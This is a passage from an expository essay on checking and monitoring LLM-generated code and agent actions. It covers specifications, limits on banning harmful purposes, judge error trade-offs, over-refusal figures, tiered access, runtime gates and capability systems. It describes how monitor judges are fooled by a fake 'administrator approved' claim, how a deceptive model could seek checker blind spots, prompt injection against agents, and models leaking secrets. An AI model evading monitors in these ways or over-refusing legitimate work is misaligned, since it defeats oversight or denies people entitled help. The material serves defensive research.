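A checker faces a different problem with each.

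### What the user wanted the program to do

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of whole numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which leaves out any number that occurs twice. A model usually picks one reading and writes plausible code for it.

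A formal specification removes the ambiguity by stating a condition on what the program does, precisely enough for software to check. The simplest kind is a test, which gives one input and the output it should produce. A stronger kind covers every input, for instance by requiring the result to contain exactly the numbers that occur once in the input list. Software can check such a condition each time the program runs, and a program verifier can sometimes prove that the code meets it on all inputs.

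Language models can also draft specifications. Lahiri reports that conditions written by models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. But a specification can itself be wrong. Expert reviewers rated as "strong" a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required only that every element of the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. A program that always returns an empty list meets both conditions. The specification should also have required every common element to appear in the result.

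Automated testing found this gap, but somebody has to supply the right answers for such tests. Lahiri concludes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". The TiCoder system is meant to make the user's part easier. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and prompts the user to say whether a proposed output is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share of generated code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

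Astrogator, the verification system that Livshits considers too demanding for developers, also relies on the user. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, built it for Ansible, a language for configuring computers. The user confirms a query in a formal language that resembles English, such as this one:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt"
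  to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

Software can test whether a program satisfies the user's query, but not whether the user would accept the program, because the criteria for that exist only in the user's mind. A query leaves some details open, so the programs that satisfy it normally include some that the user would reject. Astrogator therefore lists the assumptions a program makes beyond the query, such as that a certain user account exists, and the user has to judge whether they are acceptable.

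Councilman and colleagues had six models attempt each of 21 tasks ten times, which gave 1,260 programs. They ran the programs on virtual machines to find out which were correct, and compared the results with the verifier's verdicts:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 277 (83%) | 57 | 334 |
| Incorrect programs | 70 | 856 (92%) | 926 |

About 80% of the accepted programs were correct, compared with 26.5% of all programs. Most of the wrongly rejected programs used a valid alternative that the system's database of facts didn't contain, such as a web address without the ending `.git`.

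Of the 70 wrongly accepted programs, 49 came from a single task, copying a file from one place to another on the managed machine. The models wrote code that copied the file from the controlling machine instead. This gives the right result if that machine has a file with the same contents, so the verifier accepted the code and listed this condition as an assumption. A user could easily have rejected that assumption, but the experiment did not include users.

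Councilman and colleagues also wrote all the queries themselves, so their figures measure how well the verifier works with a correct query, not how often users would notice an incorrect one. They expect a language model to draft the queries eventually. The main protection against a mistranslation would then be the user reading the query.

Another safeguard is to translate the request several times and compare the versions. Livshits describes a system called ARC that does this for written policies. The comparison catches occasional slips but may miss a misreading that all the translations share. In the file-copying task, all six models produced the same unintended reading.

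Even a perfect system of this kind wouldn't enforce policy E. The archivist and the extortionist could both confirm the query "encrypt every file in this folder and delete the originals". The verifier would correctly report that the program does what each of them meant.

### What the requester will use the program for

A program that tries a list of common passwords on every account of a server and reports which ones work can help an administrator find weak passwords or help an intruder get in. A checker that receives only the program's text must give the same verdict in both cases. If a policy permits the administrator's use and forbids the intruder's, the checker will therefore either block the administrator's use or allow the intruder's.

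More computing power would not let a checker enforce a ban on harmful purposes. Rice's theorem and the other undecidability results concern facts that are determined by a program's text but that no algorithm can work out in every case. The Goldbach program either opens a connection or doesn't. An imaginary checker that could answer every question about a program's behaviour would therefore enforce policy B exactly, but it would still fail on the password program, because that program behaves identically for both users.

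A length limit doesn't help with policy E either. With a limit, a table of correct verdicts on every text exists in principle for policy B, but for policy E the table would need two verdicts for the password program. Amer and colleagues define a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and a ban on harmful uses doesn't define such a set.

It helps if the checker reads the request as well as the program, as the guard in that framework does, when people state a harmful purpose openly. But an intruder can describe the job in the administrator's words. The checker then receives the same request and program from both people and has to give them the same verdict.

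Information that the requester can't write is more useful. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested this on 123 pairs of an agent's tool calls. Within each pair, the action and the instruction behind it were byte-for-byte identical, and only a label differed, showing whether the instruction came from the user or from text returned by a tool, which might contain an attacker's words. A judge that sees only the action can do no better than chance, or 50%. With the label, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 96.7% of pairs, compared with 56.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 50% for a half-billion-parameter model.

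The label works because the system attaches it and the attacker can't change it. But it shows who gave an instruction, not what that person wants to achieve.

A checker that judges one output at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining outputs. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can combine individually permitted outputs into something that is not permitted.

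### Harm that depends on a reader

Text can also do harm through a person or machine that reads it and acts on it. Amer and colleagues model a reader as a function that maps each message to the sequence of actions the reader takes after receiving it. They call a reader instructable if an algorithm can turn any program into a message that makes the reader carry out that program exactly. They conclude in Corollary 2 that no algorithm can decide which messages lead an instructable reader to a harmful action.

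The paper's version of Rice's theorem uses a program that performs a harmful action if and only if a given machine halts when given its own code as input. The proof turns this program into a message for the reader, so an algorithm that could judge every message would solve the halting problem.

An instructable reader follows every instruction without error and has unlimited time and memory. No person is like this, and Amer and colleagues say the corollary "is not a theorem about persuasion". The corollary also doesn't automatically cover an agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page, because an agent may be easy to mislead but unable to carry out every program.

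The corollary also assumes one particular reader, but real text has many readers, who react differently. A description of a flaw in a web server can lead one reader to repair the server and another to attack it. A checker without information about who will read the description has the same problem as with the password program, even if it could predict each reader's reaction perfectly.

### What the model is aiming at

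If a model tries to hide a network connection in its code, a sound checker for policy B will stop it, whatever the model's reasons. The proof that constrained decoding produces only permitted programs does not depend on why the model proposes a token or how likely the token is, so the guarantee is the same for a careful model, a careless one and one that is trying to cause damage. Rust's compiler likewise enforces memory safety without any information about the programmer.

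Sound checkers are attractive for models that nobody fully trusts, but they guarantee only the property they check. They have no influence on which of the permitted programs a model writes. Under a perfect ban on network connections, a model could still write a payroll program that underpays some employees, or one that saves private data in a file that another program later uploads.

The guarantee also assumes that the model can't change the checker or the policy. In the experiments with CoDA, a language model wrote the automatic policies. If the model writing a policy shares the aims of the model being restricted, the policy may offer little protection.

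The aims of whoever writes the code matter much more when the checker makes mistakes. Developers usually measure a checker's error rate on ordinary examples, but a deceptive model could look for the cases that the checker gets wrong. Ray tested a simple form of deception by adding a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the request to the text that the judges read. The request itself didn't change, but the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges. Because Ray wrote the claim, the result shows how easily these judges can be misled, but not that a model would try to mislead them.

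### The trade-off for a judge that makes mistakes

Even if no checker can enforce a ban on harmful purposes exactly, a provider can still use a judge that is usually right. Such a judge will sometimes let a harmful request through (a miss) or stop a harmless one (a false block).

Ray's Theorem 2 describes the lowest rate of false blocks that any judge can achieve at each miss rate, given a fixed mix of requests and fixed information about each one. Combining judges or adding software cannot lower that rate if the information stays the same. The best rule divides how common each observation is among harmful requests by how common it is among harmless ones, and blocks the requests with the highest ratios.

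Here is an example with invented figures, in which the judge can sort requests into three groups:

| How the request looks to the judge | Share of harmful requests | Share of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Seems to state a harmful purpose | 60% | 0.1% |
| Security work with no explanation | 35% | 0.9% |
| Routine | 5% | 99% |

If the judge blocks the top two groups, it misses 5% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. To reduce the misses to 4%, it would have to block a fifth of the requests that look routine, because it can't distinguish the harmful ones. It would then block 20.8% of the harmless requests.

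The password program is the extreme case. If intruders' requests look exactly like administrators' requests, any evidence a judge could use is equally common in both groups, so a judge that blocks 95% of the intruders' requests also blocks 95% of the administrators'.

Even a judge that misses 5% and wrongly blocks 1% will mostly block harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful:

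| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 99,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | 999 |
| Passed | 5 | 98,901 |

The judge blocks 1,094 requests, of which 95 (about 9%) are harmful. A provider that suspended the account behind every blocked request would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. If the judge instead blocked only requests that seem to state a harmful purpose, about 38% of the blocked requests would be harmful, but it would let through 40 of the 100 harmful requests.

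Ray also measured the trade-off, with 23 judges and 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. Ray used part of the data to set a threshold for each judge that would guarantee a maximum miss rate. With a maximum of 5%, every judge had to block everything, probably because the sample was too small. The usual method needs at least 19 harmful examples to guarantee 5%, and half of the data contains only 17 or 18. With a maximum of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

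Theorem 2 assumes that blocking one request doesn't affect later ones. But a blocked agent may try something else, so Ray also ran an agent with a judge in place. Without a judge, attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 runs. A 3-billion-parameter judge cut this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 12% of calls, but attacks still succeeded in 30 runs, a drop that was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3-billion-parameter judge, and 5 succeeded only with it.

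These judges were small and looked for injected instructions, which are easier to define than harmful purposes. Larger models may well do better. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's figures from one cybersecurity evaluation, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. It adds that Astra may also refuse legitimate requests, such as those from someone who wants to find and repair a vulnerability. To tell whether a model judges better or is just stricter, one needs its refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests.

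### Limiting access by who is asking

By Theorem 2, a judge can reduce both kinds of error only if it receives better information, such as the identity of the person asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) explains the company's programme in these terms. It says the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a developer who wants to fix the code or from someone who wants to attack it, and that this ambiguity had caused earlier restrictions to hinder good-faith work.

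The programme now has the name Daybreak. Its help page describes three levels of access:

| Level | Who can have it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ordinary users | nothing; the usual safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | approved individuals and organisations | fewer refusals from some general models, for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | approved organisations | specialised cybersecurity models, for work such as authorised penetration testing |

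Individuals who apply must have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI also considers what applicants intend to do, and approval isn't automatic. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and some safeguards still apply at the Red level.

The differences between the levels can be large. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work in testing. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2% at the Daybreak Blue level. For this kind of work, nearly all of the difference therefore came from access to the specialised model.

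The base rate explains why a provider might relax its judge for approved users. If only 1 in 100,000 of their requests is harmful (an invented figure), the judge from the earlier example would block about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it caught, causing approved users a lot of trouble while preventing very little harm.

But a user's identity is only evidence of their purpose. An approved tester may turn against an employer, and a thief may take over an approved account, though the security key makes that harder. A checker also can't tell from a program's text whether its user has permission to test the target. The provider has to rely on its terms of use, monitoring and the threat of withdrawing access.

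The restriction also excludes some people with legitimate needs, since individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. And a provider can restrict only its own models, while OpenAI expected many capable models to become widely available, including open-weight ones. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues had recommended access controls and user monitoring. They argued that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where people manage risks they can't eliminate.

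### Forbidding actions instead of purposes

Another option is to list forbidden actions instead of forbidden purposes. Amer and colleagues favour controlling an agent's actions over judging in advance the text that requests them. A monitor can enforce such a list exactly if it observes every action and can stop any of them.

In Ray's example of an assistant that handles email and payments, software can check two of the rules exactly. One limits the total that the assistant may transfer to any recipient in a day, and the other forbids it to send anything after the user withdraws permission. A third rule forbids emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Checking the list is easy, but somebody or something has to judge what counts as personal information.

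The case for rules that list actions is that people can review and test them before use. The rules also apply to everyone alike, so nobody gains by lying about their purpose.

The argument against this is that the list may leave out what made the program objectionable. The archivist and the extortionist perform the same actions, so a ban on deleting the original files stops both, and without the ban both can go ahead. Amer and colleagues note that a program may do nothing more unusual than write a file and still be harmful because of what it writes.

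They also warn that code that obeys a policy may still be unsafe, because the policy may fail to cover a danger. A rule may also block something that people need to protect themselves, such as an unfamiliar technique for finding a vulnerability. For rules that depend on meaning or effect, they recommend stating an acceptable error rate, and the kind of use and attacker it assumes, instead of requiring that no violation ever occur.

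Rules about actions work best where the harm comes from a lack of permission. An extortionist doesn't own the folder he encrypts, and an intruder isn't the server's administrator. A rule that only a folder's owner may encrypt its contents would stop the extortionist but allow an archivist to encrypt her own files, and enforcing it doesn't require knowing either person's purpose. The computer running the program has to enforce this rule, because it records who owns each folder, while the program's text doesn't show whose folder will be encrypted.

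Such a rule can't stop someone who has permission. An employee who is allowed to encrypt the company's files might do so and then demand money for the key. Before the demand, the employee has done only what a colleague making a secure archive would do, and the demand may be made by telephone rather than in the code.

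## Which policies should be enforced at generation, and which later?

A checker that runs during generation can inspect only the code written so far, and perhaps the user's request, and it can block the next token. A checker that runs on finished code can inspect the whole text and keep the program from running. A monitor that runs during execution can inspect the actions the program has taken so far, with the real file names, addresses and amounts, and it can block the next action.

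A monitor can't enforce policy A, which bans a function's name from a program's text, because the program's actions don't show which names its text contains.

### An exact monitor for network connections

No checker of program text can exactly enforce policy B, which forbids opening a network connection, but Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can. They describe a policy by the sequences of actions that are bad, and any sequence that begins with a bad one is also bad. Before each action, the monitor adds that action to the sequence so far and tests whether the result is bad. By their Theorem 2, an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences are bad.

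A sequence violates policy B if it contains an attempt to connect, and an algorithm can check this by reading the sequence once. The monitor therefore stops a program exactly when its next action is an attempt to connect, so it never interferes with a program that complies.

This works under three conditions. The policy must name the forbidden actions, and the monitor must observe every action and be able to stop each one. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, examine how these conditions can fail for device drivers that a model rewrites for each machine:

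- A driver that can write directly into the computer's memory can change data without asking the monitor.
- If the monitor inspects a request and then lets the program carry it out, the program may alter the request in between. Hu and colleagues therefore have the monitor perform every action itself.
- An action may not show what it is part of. The same write to a disk block could belong to creating, deleting or renaming a folder. A rule against deleting folders needs a monitor that receives file operations, not disk writes.

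Theirs is a position paper, and they have not built the system.

### When the harm is a text

Suppose a program writes a script and emails it to someone, and the policy forbids sending any script that would open a network connection. The monitor can hold the email while it examines the script, but no algorithm can determine in every case whether a script would open a connection.

Proposition 1 of Amer and colleagues gives the general result that if no algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, no monitor can exactly enforce a ban on delivering them. This follows because writing a text and then delivering it breaks the ban exactly when the text is forbidden, so an algorithm that could judge these sequences of actions could also judge the texts.

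If the script later runs on a computer with its own monitor, that monitor can still stop the connection. A coding assistant also delivers text when it hands a program to its user. The provider's checks end at that point, so exact enforcement of policy B depends on the user's computer.

### Gates before irreversible actions

An agent's tool calls often have effects that nobody can undo. Ray studies gates that receive each proposed call and must allow it, block it or replace it before it takes effect. To enforce the daily cap on transfers in Ray's example, the gate keeps a separate total for each recipient and day. With a cap of $500, it works like this:

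| Proposed transfer | Total before | Gate's response | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, $300 to Ann | $0 | allows it | $300 |
| Monday, $250 to Ann | $300 | blocks it | $300 |
| Monday, $250 to Bob | $0 | allows it | $250 |
| Tuesday, $250 to Ann | $0 | allows it | $250 |

The date has to come from a trusted clock, or the assistant could start a new total whenever it liked.

Ray requires a gate to keep every run within the policy and to leave compliant runs unchanged. If the gate can run any algorithm and the policy permits at least one run, the gate can meet both requirements if and only if the policy is a safety property and an algorithm can decide which beginnings of runs are still acceptable. Theorem 1 gives the matching result for gates whose memory consists only of stored values and counters like the totals above. Both results allow the gate to consult tests, such as whether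 an email contains personal information, but assume the tests are always right, which a fallible judge isn't.

Gates can enforce fewer policies than edit automata, which are monitors that can hold actions back. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, as in the apple market example. A gate has to decide as soon as the assistant proposes the payment, before there is any way to tell whether a confirmation will follow.

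People who write rules for gates also want to find mistakes before the rules are used, such as a rule that can never block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can detect this mistake in every rule that uses two counters which can go down as well as up. An algorithm can detect it in a class of simpler rules that includes spending caps, where totals only grow.

### Holding back what can wait

A system can keep file changes provisional until it has checked them, whereas a payment may be irreversible. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to monitor agents that run shell commands. It runs each command in a temporary layer on top of the file system, which leaves the real files unchanged, and intercepts network requests with a local proxy. It traces the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as copying or uploading.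 If the policy permits these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

Tether can enforce a stricter rule in place of policy D, which says that what outsiders see must never depend on a secret. It labels each file as public or sensitive, and the labels follow the data:

1. The agent uploads a public status report to an outside site. Tether allows it.
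2. The agent copies a sensitive inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but now labels the report as sensitive.
3. The agent runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks it.

A checker that reads only the text of each command can't distinguish the first upload from the second, because the two commands are identical.

If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them, even if none did. This avoids missed leaks but causes some false alarms. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two benchmarks for coding agents, with 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs in total. Tether blocked every attack that they counted as in scope, and raised false alarms on 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other.

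The perfect score excludes attacks that broke no rule about the flow of data. It also excludes runs involving things that Tether can't trace in detail, such as databases and background services, although Tether can block access to them altogether. Tether needs someone to label the sensitive files, and its translation of system calls has to be correct. Sistla and colleagues proved general properties of their policy language in Lean, but they checked the translation by fuzzing, which means running it on many generated inputs.

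### Programs that come with a proof

In proof-carrying code, which Necula proposed in 1997, a program's author supplies a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and the recipient's computer verifies the proof before running the program. The author has to find the proof, which may be very hard, but verifying it is mechanical and doesn't require the recipient to trust the author.

For a program that only does arithmetic, the proof of policy B might show, instruction by instruction, that none opens a connection. The Goldbach program connects only if it finds a counterexample to the conjecture, so proving that it satisfies policy B would require proving the conjecture. The recipient rejects the program until someone finds a proof, even if the program is safe.

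Proof-carrying code is therefore sound but not permissive, and a better proof system can't fully fix this. If every safe program had a proof, an algorithm could list all safe programs by searching through all proofs, but Amer and colleagues show that no algorithm can list them all.

The first version required people to write the proofs by hand. Schneider notes that for some policies a compiler can produce them automatically from programs in type-safe languages. Language models may extend this. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for the proof assistant Rocq, given a template and human guidance. The proof shows that one compiler transformation preserves the meaning of every program that terminates. According to *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof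 Assistants* (2025), only a small part of Rocq has to be correct for its proof checking to be reliable. If a model makes a mistake in a proof, Rocq therefore rejects the proof instead of giving a false guarantee.

Hu and colleagues object that a program proven to follow a policy can still break it without warning if the proof assumes something false about the hardware or the compiler introduces an error. A model that rewrites a driver for each machine would also have to prove each version, whereas a monitor that checks the driver's actions can stay the same.

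### Programs that contain their own monitor

Instead of proving that a program complies, a tool can add the monitor to it. The tool inserts a test before each instruction that matters to the policy, along with variables that record the automaton's state. Under the rule against sending messages after reading a secret file, part of a program might become:

```python
secret_read = secret_read or path == SECRET
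data = read(path)

if secret_read:
    halt()
send(message)
```

The original program contained only the calls to `read` and `send`. It must not be able to change `secret_read`, or it could reset the variable to `False` before sending. Schneider describes prototypes, called SASI, for Intel machine code and Java's virtual machine, in which only the inserted code can use such variables. The tool can also remove tests that its analysis shows are unnecessary, such as the test for a message that the program always sends before reading any file. The recipient has to trust the tool, but not the program's author.

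### Sending everything through one interface

A decoder can arrange for the same protection while the model writes. Suppose it allows programs to reach files and the network only through a monitored library called `gate`. The model might write:

```python
page = gate.fetch(address)
```

The checker accepts this line before the value of `address` is known. When the program runs, the library receives the actual address and rejects it unless it is on an approved list. Because the library checks the address, which can't be determined from the text, the decoder only has to enforce a rule about wording, and it can do that exactly.

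The language must also prevent programs from bypassing the library. It can't allow other imports that reach files or the network, functions such as `eval` that run text as code, or ways to look up functions by name while the program runs. Without these, a program can't evade the rule by assembling a banned function's name from pieces.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind called TACIT, although it checks each finished piece of code rather than each token. The agent writes in a restricted version of the programming language Scala and can reach a file or the network only through a capability, a value that grants access and can't be forged. The compiler tracks where capabilities go and rejects code that could bypass them, and the library checks details such as file paths at run time. *LACUNA*, which has a model fill in pieces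 of a running program, also uses capabilities. New code can use only the capabilities available at the place where it is inserted.

TACIT also protects secrets by wrapping them. The agent's code may process a wrapped secret only with functions that have no capabilities, so these functions can't write it to a file or send it anywhere. Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials per model, including some with injected instructions and some with direct requests for secrets. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, but neither revealed any with it.

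The restrictions had little effect on ordinary work. In simulated customer service, three models completed 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks by writing restricted Scala than by calling tools directly. On a set of real software repairs, MiniMax M2.5's success rate dropped from 43.3% to 41.7%. TACIT doesn't prevent leaks through timing, and if the agent is allowed to start an outside command, the compiler can't control what that command does.

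No published system seems to impose such an interface on general-purpose code token by token. Agent-C, introduced in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does something similar for single tool calls. It enforces rules about the sequence of actions, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order. Agent-C records earlier calls and their results. While the model writes the next call, a solver tests whether adding it to the record would break a rule. If so, Agent-C makes the model go back and write something else. With commercial models whose full token probabilities aren't available, it has the model write the whole call again.

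On simulated customer service, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed more tasks. Agent-C has an advantage over a decoder that checks a whole program because earlier calls have already run, so Agent-C's record contains what they returned.

### The five policies

| Policy | Where to enforce it | Exact or over-blocking | What people must trust |
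|---|---|---|---|
| A: the text never calls a named function | at generation or on finished code | exact for a fixed list of spellings | the checker and the list |
| B: the program never opens a network connection | at run time | exact | that the monitor observes every connection and can stop it |
| | at generation, by banning or wrapping network code | a ban over-blocks; a wrapper keeps all safe behaviour | the checker, and that no other route to the network exists |
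| C: every file the program opens is eventually closed | at generation, in a language whose programs always finish | over-blocks | the checker and the proof that programs finish |
| D: what outsiders see never depends on a secret | before running, with types, or at run time, with labels | over-blocks | the labels, and that outsiders can't use timing or other side channels |
| E: the program is not meant to harm anyone | nowhere | neither | |

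The row for policy C relies on a guarantee from *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, whose method produces scripts that always terminate and run without errors. If a decoder also requires every path through such a script to close the files it opens, the script will close them all. Requiring termination rules out servers and other programs meant to run indefinitely. A monitor that inserts missing actions when a program ends doesn't help with these either.

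### Early and late checks

Early checks catch mistakes near their source, as in the Rust example. They also keep unsafe code from reaching anyone who might run it without a runtime monitor. Odersky and colleagues point out that a type check covers every possible input and adds no monitoring overhead while the program runs.

A monitor may also be able to respond only by halting the program, which can itself do harm. If a program is about to read outside an array, halting it prevents a data leak but may take a website offline. An attacker who wants the site offline can then send the same input again. A check during generation can lead the model to write code that rejects the input and keeps running. Halting can also leave a job half done, such as when a program has charged a customer but not yet recorded the order.

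Late checks cover libraries and handwritten code, and they don't require control over the model. They are also the last chance to stop an action that can't be reversed. Another advantage is that they work with real values. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the operating system asks a driver to write data at disk address 100, and the driver tries to write it at 200. Both addresses are valid, so a permissions rule would allow the write. A monitor that has kept the original request can compare the two addresses and block the write.

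These checks are still needed when code runs in isolation. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) reports that isolation alone did not prevent attacks that used only what the environment permitted. For example, an agent allowed to send email from inside a sandbox can still send the wrong file to the wrong person.

Using both checks can reveal faults in the early one. If a decoder is supposed to keep all network code out of a program and the monitor later stops that program from opening a connection, the decoder's rule has a gap, which developers can find by examining the program.
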